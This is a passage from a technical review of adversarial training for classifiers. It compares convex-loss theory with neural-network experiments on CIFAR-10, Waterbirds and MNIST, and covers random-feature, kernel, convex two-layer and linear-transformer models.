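A convex loss can misrepresent robust classification error when the classification problem is noisy, but it doesn't always. For Gaussian clusters, every linear classifier's margin after the attack is normally distributed with some mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and its robust error depends only on $m/s$. If we rescale two classifiers to have the same $s$, the one with the larger $m$ has both the lower robust error and the lower expected logistic loss. Minimising the worst-case logistic risk therefore gives the best robust linear classifier, provided some classifier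 has a positive $m$. The linear loss of Min and colleagues lacks this property because they limit each weight, which prevents the rescaling.

In other noisy problems, one can measure the effect of the loss by fitting the model to a very large sample and comparing its robust error with that of the best linear classifier. In two or three dimensions, a grid search over directions and intercepts finds that classifier. Any gap that persists as the sample grows comes from the surrogate or the regulariser, not from a shortage of data.

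## Tests of the convex results on neural networks

Each convex problem gives a reason why adversarial training might reduce accuracy, and each reason implies a pattern to look for in neural networks. If a shortage of data is the cause, the loss of standard accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, and unlabelled inputs should help remove it. If attacks target the useful part of an input, adversarial training should backfire on small samples. Stopping training early should improve robustness even when the labels are clean. Researchers have found all four patterns in image classifiers, at least in part, but a network can show the same pattern as a convex problem for a different reason.

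### More labelled images

In 2019, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of various sizes, using either standard training or adversarial training against maximum-norm attacks of several radii. The gap in standard test error between the two methods shrank as the subsets grew, as it had in the staircase problem. They extrapolated that enough data would close the gap.

The direction of this trend is informative because it differs between the convex problems. In the linear regression problem of Javanmard and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the standard risk with few samples and raised it with many. In the Gaussian clusters of Chen and colleagues, the gap widened before it closed. Over the sizes tested, the trend on CIFAR-10 is closer to that in the staircase problem than to either of these.

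The extrapolation to zero is much less certain. If $k$ is the size of a training set relative to the smallest subset, gaps of $4+8/\sqrt k$ and $12/k^{0.264}$ percentage points differ by at most 0.4 points as $k$ goes from 1 to 10. Noise between training runs could easily hide that difference. As $k$ grows further, the first gap levels off at 4 points, as it would if accuracy and robustness conflicted, while the second falls to zero.

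On MNIST, as on the staircase with no slope, adversarial training gave lower standard error than standard training, and its advantage faded as the training set grew. The cause is probably different, though, because the benefit on the staircase depended on noise in the targets, and few MNIST digits are mislabelled.

The effect of adversarial training on standard accuracy also depends on the type of perturbation. In their 2020 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues let the adversary rotate CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by about a tenth of their width. Training on the worst of ten random transformations raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% and robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%. The linear theory allows for this, since enforcing a constraint that the true function satisfies can raise standard accuracy as well as lower it.

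### Extra unlabelled images

For noiseless linear regression, robust self-training never has a higher standard risk than the model that supplied the labels. Raghunathan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images from the Tiny Images collection. They combined it with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES, a method by Zhang and colleagues that adds a penalty on how much an attack can change the model's predictions. The attacks had a maximum-norm radius of 8/255, and the test attack took 20 gradient steps.

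| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, labelled images only | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Standard self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust consistency training | 83.2% | 56.5% |

Adversarial training on the labelled images alone lowered standard accuracy by 7.9 points. Robust self-training recovered 4.5 of those points and also improved robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy was still 3.4 points below standard training and 4.6 points below standard self-training, which is the fairer comparison because it used the same unlabelled images. With TRADES, these gaps were 5.5 and 6.7 points respectively.

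The linear guarantee therefore fails for this network at this radius. The results at small radii were closer to the theorem, because robust self-training had a lower standard error than standard training at every labelled training set size. It also helped most on small training sets, where adversarial training had done the most harm, improving on adversarial training by about three times as many points as on large sets.

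The shortfall at 8/255 may have occurred because one or more of the theorem's assumptions did not hold. A larger perturbation is more likely to change what an image shows, which would violate consistency. Half a million images may be too few to determine a large network's predictions. The projection argument also requires a convex set of predictors, which neural networks do not form. Finally, the optimiser may not have found the best solution. The experiment did not vary any of these factors separately.

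The last two rows of the table are better evidence that the method works for the reason the linear analysis gives. In that analysis, predictions on unlabelled inputs must stay close to the standard model's and not change under perturbation. Standard self-training imposes only the first requirement and has almost no robustness. Robust consistency training imposes only the second on the unlabelled images, and its standard accuracy is even lower than that of adversarial training without those images. Matching the standard model's predictions seems to protect standard accuracy in networks too.

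Standard accuracy can also be improved without unlabelled data. The same comparison includes interpolated adversarial training, which adds blended images to adversarial training. It reached 93.6% standard accuracy and 45.1% robust accuracy, the latter close to that of ordinary adversarial training. The original 50,000 images were apparently enough to recover most of the standard accuracy lost at that level of robustness. This agrees with the minimum-norm regression result, where the harm depended on which solution the learner picked as well as on the sample.

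These results date from 2020. Kumano (2026) found in experiments that adversarial training still lowered the standard accuracy of image-classifying transformers (*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*). Those networks solved different tasks, so the size of the drop is not comparable with the CIFAR-10 figures.

### Masks, blur and lighting

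Clarysse and colleagues tested for their small-sample effect on two image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the adversary could black out any 2-by-2-pixel square. On Waterbirds, which consists of water and land birds pasted onto random backgrounds, the adversary could add motion blur to the bird or change its brightness. On both datasets, adversarial training raised the robust error when the training set was small and lowered it when the training set was large.

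These experiments handle the inner maximisation well. A 32-by-32 image has only 961 positions for the mask, and Clarysse and colleagues tried all of them at test time. For lighting, they tried 65 brightness levels in testing and 33 in training. A weak attack during testing therefore can't explain the results.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a search during training that needed less computation and looked for the worst mask only among the positions where the loss was most sensitive to the pixels. Searching more positions made the adversarially trained network less robust. If a poor search had caused the harm, a better one should have reduced it. The result fits the linear theory, because a more exact attack covers the informative part of the image more reliably, so the network learns to rely on it less.

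The outer optimisation is harder to rule out as a cause of the harm. Clarysse and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay by robust error on held-out images. The Waterbirds networks fitted their training sets perfectly, but this only shows that the optimiser found one of many solutions. Early stopping didn't remove the harm. With 20 training images and the lighting attack, the robust error was 33.5% after early-stopped adversarial training and 29.1% after early-stopped standard training.

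Splitting the robust error on Waterbirds into standard error and susceptibility showed that, on small samples, adversarial training made predictions slightly less susceptible to the attack but raised the standard error by more. The linear model behaves this way only for some settings.

In the linear problem, adversarial training moves weight from the one useful coordinate to noise. Nobody has shown that the bird classifiers do the equivalent, but Waterbirds makes this easy to test because its backgrounds are independent of the label, and so correspond to the noise coordinates. One could paste each test bird onto several new backgrounds and count how often the prediction changes. If adversarial training on 20 images makes the network more sensitive to the background, that would strongly support the linear explanation. If sensitivity stays the same while accuracy falls, the network is failing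 for some other reason.

### Stopping training early

Rice and colleagues reported robust overfitting in deep networks, where robust test error rises late in adversarial training while the training loss is still falling. Noisy labels are an obvious possible cause, so Donhauser and colleagues trained shallow networks on a cleaned version of MNIST containing only 1s and 3s, with very little label noise. Networks whose training was stopped early were still more robust than networks trained to convergence.

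This agrees with the linear result, where overfitting occurred without wrong labels. It does not show that the networks overfit for the same reason, because the linear proofs rely on an exact formula for the worst perturbation, and there is no such formula for networks.

Tracking the margin of every training image during training on the digits would help to settle this, with each margin measured after the attack and divided by a measure of the network's overall scale. In the linear account, the smallest margin keeps rising while the average margin falls and the network becomes less robust on new images. If both the smallest and average margins keep rising while robust test accuracy falls, something else is causing the overfitting.

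### What a linear model leaves out

A linear classifier works with fixed features, whereas a network learns its own, and this can change which solution training prefers even when the set of possible functions stays the same. Suppose we write each weight of a linear classifier as a product of two trainable numbers, $\theta_j=a_jb_j$. The model can represent exactly the same classifiers as before. But a ridge penalty on the factors satisfies

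$$\tfrac12\sum_j(a_j^2+b_j^2)\ge\sum_j|a_jb_j|=\|\theta\|_1,$$

with equality when the two factors of each product have the same size. At the global minimum, penalising the factors is therefore the same as penalising $\|\theta\|_1$. A ridge penalty has become a Lasso penalty.

This change reverses the result of Clarysse and colleagues in their 50-point example. With an ordinary ridge penalty that shrinks to zero, adversarial training at radius 4.5 gives a robust error of about 31%. With the penalty on the factors instead, the limiting classifier is $\theta^*$, which has the largest margin for a fixed $\|\theta\|_1$ and no robust error. So even the simplest two-layer model can avoid harm that adversarial training is certain to cause in the one-layer model.

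The worst perturbation is harder to find in a network than in a convex problem, because gradient attacks can stop at a local maximum of the loss instead of the global one. A network's training loss also has many minima, so the optimiser helps determine which function the network learns.

Several models in between add some of these complications but not others:

| Model | What training adjusts | Minimisation over the model | Worst perturbation |
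|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | Output weights only | Convex | Usually approximate |
| Kernel with perturbed features | Weights on fixed features | Convex | Exact |
| Two-layer network in convex form | Hidden and output weights | Convex | Exact under a restriction |
| Linear transformer | How examples become a classifier | Not convex | Exact |

### Random features

A random-feature model is a two-layer network whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values. Only the output weights are trained, and the prediction is linear in them, so the outer problem is convex. But the perturbation passes through the hidden layer, so the inner problem can have several local maxima.

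A gradient attack can miss the worst case even in a network with two hidden units. One example is the function $(x)_++3(-x)_+$, where $(t)_+$ is the larger of $t$ and 0. Suppose the input is 0.02, the target is 0 and the radius is 0.1. The function rises to the right of the input, so a gradient attack starting from the input moves right and stops at 0.12, where the prediction is 0.12. The worst case is at $-0.08$, where the prediction is 0.24 and the squared loss is four times as large. A random starting point helps here, but with many inputs and hidden units there may be too many peaks to search.

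Convexity in the output weights removes only one of the two sources of failure. Hamed Hassani and Adel Javanmard extended the exact high-dimensional analysis of adversarial training to random-feature models in 2024. Training does not change the random features, so such results can show how a nonlinear layer affects the risks but not what happens when adversarial training changes that layer.

### Kernels with perturbed features

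Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, avoid the difficult inner problem by letting the adversary perturb the features instead of the input. A kernel method is linear in a fixed list of features $\phi(x)$, which may be infinitely long, and never computes them individually. It needs only their inner products, given by a kernel function $k(x,x')$. If the adversary can add any vector of length up to $\rho$ to $\phi(x)$, the worst squared loss is

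$$\big(|y-f(x)|+\rho\|f\|\big)^2,$$

where $\|f\|$ is the length of the weight vector on the features. This is the linear formula again, so the inner maximum is exact and the outer problem is convex.

Their algorithm solves a series of ordinary kernel ridge regressions. It uses the fact that $(a+b)^2$ is the smallest value of $a^2/s+b^2/(1-s)$ for $s$ between 0 and 1. For the current fit, the best $s$ for each example gives that example a weight of $1+\rho\|f\|/|y_i-f(x_i)|$, and the ridge penalty becomes

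$$\rho^2+\rho\,\frac{\text{average absolute residual}}{\|f\|}.$$

Noisier targets leave larger residuals, which automatically strengthen the penalty. This helps explain why a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ works without knowledge of the noise level, as in the 2023 linear results.

Robustness to perturbed features implies robustness to perturbed inputs, but only within a certain distance. For the Gaussian kernel $k(x,x')=e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2}$, two feature vectors are $\sqrt{2-2k(x,x')}$ apart. A feature radius of $\rho$ therefore covers every input perturbation of length up to

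$$\sqrt{\frac1\gamma\ln\frac{2}{2-\rho^2}}.$$

The paper's list of covered perturbations uses $\rho$ where it should use $\rho^2$, which overstates the guarantee. With $\gamma=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, the covered distance is 0.07, not 0.23.

One of the experiments used Abalone, a standard dataset for predicting the age of shellfish from body measurements. The scores are $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that the model explains. A negative score means the model does worse than always predicting the average.

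| Training method | No attack | Maximum-norm attack, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | −0.16 |
| Perturbed inputs, maximum norm | 0.57 | −0.11 |
| Perturbed features, radius 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Perturbed features, radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Training on perturbed features gave far more robustness than training on perturbed inputs, even though the test attack perturbed inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect this is because their formulation is easier to optimise. They may be right, but a feature radius of 0.1 also imposes a stronger penalty than the input attacks did. The paper gives the input radius as 0.05 in one place and 0.1 in another.

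One can check the suspicion without training anything new. Both methods produce the same kind of function, so one can compare the two functions' *input-perturbed* training losses at the radius used for training. If the function trained on perturbed features has the lower loss, the input-perturbed training run failed to minimise its own objective. If it has the higher loss, the comparison shows no such failure, and the extra robustness more likely comes from the stronger penalty.

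The drop from 0.56 to 0.38 without an attack can't confirm the staircase explanation, although it looks like the familiar trade-off. Like a ball of inputs in linear regression, a ball around $\phi(x)$ is not consistent unless the true function is zero. The loss of accuracy may come from this inconsistency, in which case it would persist with more data. The kernel's features are also fixed in advance, so the model does not learn features. Ribeiro and colleagues hope to extend their method to the kernel limit often used to analyse infinitely wide networks, but features are fixed in that limit too.

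### Two-layer networks as convex problems

One can keep both learned features and convexity by rewriting a two-layer network. Let the network be $f(x)=\sum_j a_j(x^\top u_j)_+$, with a ridge penalty on all its weights. Each hidden unit is switched on for some training inputs and off for the rest. Scaling $u_j$ up and $a_j$ down by the same factor doesn't change the function, and the smallest penalty from such a scaling is $|a_j|\,\|u_j\|_2$. One can therefore describe each unit by the vector $v_j=|a_j|u_j$ and the sign of $a_j$, with a penalty of $\|v_j\|_2$.

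If two units with vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ have the same sign and are on for the same training inputs, replacing them with one unit whose vector is $v_1+v_2$ leaves every training prediction unchanged and, by the triangle inequality, does not raise the penalty. So one vector is enough for each sign and on-off pattern. Once the patterns are fixed, the training predictions are linear in these vectors, and each pattern is a set of linear constraints. With a convex loss, the problem is therefore convex, and its solution is a global minimum for any network wide enough to hold the units it uses.

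The number of patterns limits which problems can be solved. Fifty inputs in general position have 100 patterns in two dimensions but about 5.2 billion in ten. Practical versions must sample the patterns, and the resulting smaller problem may miss the best network.

An attack can also switch units on or off. If the adversary chooses from a short list of points, the patterns can include all of them. If it can choose any point in a ball around the input, one can require every unit to keep the same state throughout the ball, which means $x^\top v\ge\epsilon\|v\|_*$ for a unit that is on and $x^\top v\le-\epsilon\|v\|_*$ for one that is off. The network is then linear within each ball, and the closed-form worst case applies. These constraints are convex, but they exclude any network in which a unit switches inside the ball around a training input.

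The noiseless staircase shows what happens when the model learns where to bend. The network has one input, and its linear term and biases are unpenalised. Each hidden unit adds one bend, and the ridge penalty becomes the total change in slope. As before, suppose that the sample contains only the integers 0 to 4, that $\epsilon=0.1$, and that the penalty is just strong enough to determine which perfect fit is learned.

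Standard training returns the line $y=x$, which has no bends. Robust training requires a function that is level around each integer and climbs in between, with an average slope of 1.25. The function that does this with the smallest penalty is exactly level from 4 to 4.1, and it stays level after that because any later bend would add to the penalty. It predicts 4 at $x=9$, where the spline predicted 4.16 and the true value is 9. Its excess squared error is about 0.52, slightly more than the spline's 0.49. Learning the features does not remove the harm here, although the factorised classifier showed that it can in another problem.

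Because the convex form gives the global minimum, it can also isolate the effect of the optimiser. One could fit the same small network by gradient descent and with a convex solver, using the same data, attack and penalty. If gradient descent ends with a higher training loss, it has failed to reach the global minimum. If the losses agree but the learned functions differ, the objective has several global minima and the optimiser determines which one is reached.

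### Linear transformers that learn from examples

A transformer is a network that processes a sequence of items and uses a step called attention to combine information across them. Large language models are transformers, and they can often pick up a new task from a few examples in their input without any change to their weights. Kumano studies this in-context learning on tasks that each have two Gaussian clusters in a randomly rotated space. The transformer receives $N$ unperturbed, labelled examples and must predict the label of one new input, which the adversary may move by a Euclidean distance of up to $\epsilon$. Adversarial training covers many such tasks, and the test uses a new task.

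The transformers are linear, meaning that they lack the softmax step of ordinary attention. A single layer can use the examples to compute the label-weighted sample mean, the estimator from the two-cluster problem of Schmidt and colleagues, and score the new input with it. Each further layer can multiply by the covariance once more. The layers can then combine $\theta^*,\Sigma\theta^*,\Sigma^2\theta^*$ and so on into the weights of the best robust classifier,

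$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\theta^*,$$

where $\tau$ grows with the radius and is zero without an attack. The number of layers that is sure to be enough is the number of different variances among the directions that separate the clusters.

The transformer's output is linear in the new input because the other items' representations never depend on it, so the worst perturbation has an exact formula. However, the training loss is not convex in the transformer's weights, because the layers multiply them together. The model is therefore a useful complement to random features, where the outer problem of minimising the loss over the weights is easier than the inner problem of finding the worst perturbation.

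Kumano proves that the robust error of the global minimisers of adversarial training approaches the best possible as the numbers of tasks and examples grow. With $T$ training tasks and $N$ examples, the excess error is at most of order $1/\sqrt T+1/N$. If the directions that separate the clusters have at least two different variances, the robust error of standard training stays a fixed amount above the best possible, even with unlimited tasks and examples. As in the problem of Schmidt and colleagues, robust prediction can need on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples where standard prediction needs one.

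These theorems assume that training has found a global minimum. Kumano proves convergence only for a two-layer case with at most two relevant variances, where gradient descent takes infinitely small steps and adjusts just one matrix in the last layer. Simulations give some reassurance for deeper models. In 100 dimensions with ten different variances, a ten-layer transformer trained with an ordinary optimiser came very close to the best robust error. A two-layer transformer did almost as well, so the depth condition is sufficient but not necessary.

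Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with softmax attention to tell pairs of image classes apart, using different classes for training and testing:

| Dataset | Standard accuracy, standard → adversarial training | Robust accuracy, standard → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.4% → 67.0% | 27.6% → 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | 78.0% → 74.6% | 23.8% → 62.4% |

Each figure is an average over five runs. The drop of 10.4 points in standard accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is more than three standard errors. The 3.4-point drop on Caltech-256 is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

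In Kumano's theory, the loss of standard accuracy comes from a conflict and persists even with unlimited data. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute a similar loss on CIFAR-10 to a shortage of data. A single drop in standard accuracy is consistent with both explanations, but repeating the experiment with more training classes and more examples per task would help distinguish them, because only a loss caused by limited data should disappear.

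### A test with a known true function

Even a series of growing datasets of natural images leaves doubt, because nobody knows the true function or whether the perturbations are consistent with it. One could instead use a robust classifier as the true function, label a large pool of images with its predictions, and discard every image whose label an attack within the chosen radius can change. Student networks with the same architecture as this teacher would then be trained on increasingly large samples from the pool, with standard and with adversarial training.

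The teacher's own weights define a student that is both accurate and robust, so such a student is known to exist. If adversarial training still reduces accuracy on small samples, and the reduction disappears as the sample grows, a shortage of data is enough to produce the trend seen on CIFAR-10. If the reduction instead levels off above zero, a lower robust training loss at the teacher's weights, rescaled if necessary, than at the student's means that training failed to minimise its objective. If the student's loss is as low as the teacher's, the remaining reduction comes from which of several good fits the student's training selects.

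The attack used to filter the images might miss some perturbations, so a method that can prove robustness would be safer. A teacher's labels may also be easier for a network to learn than human labels, so it would help to train a second set of students on the same images with human labels. If the gap closed for the teacher's labels but levelled off for the human ones, the more likely explanation would be a conflict in the real task or a function that the architecture can't represent.
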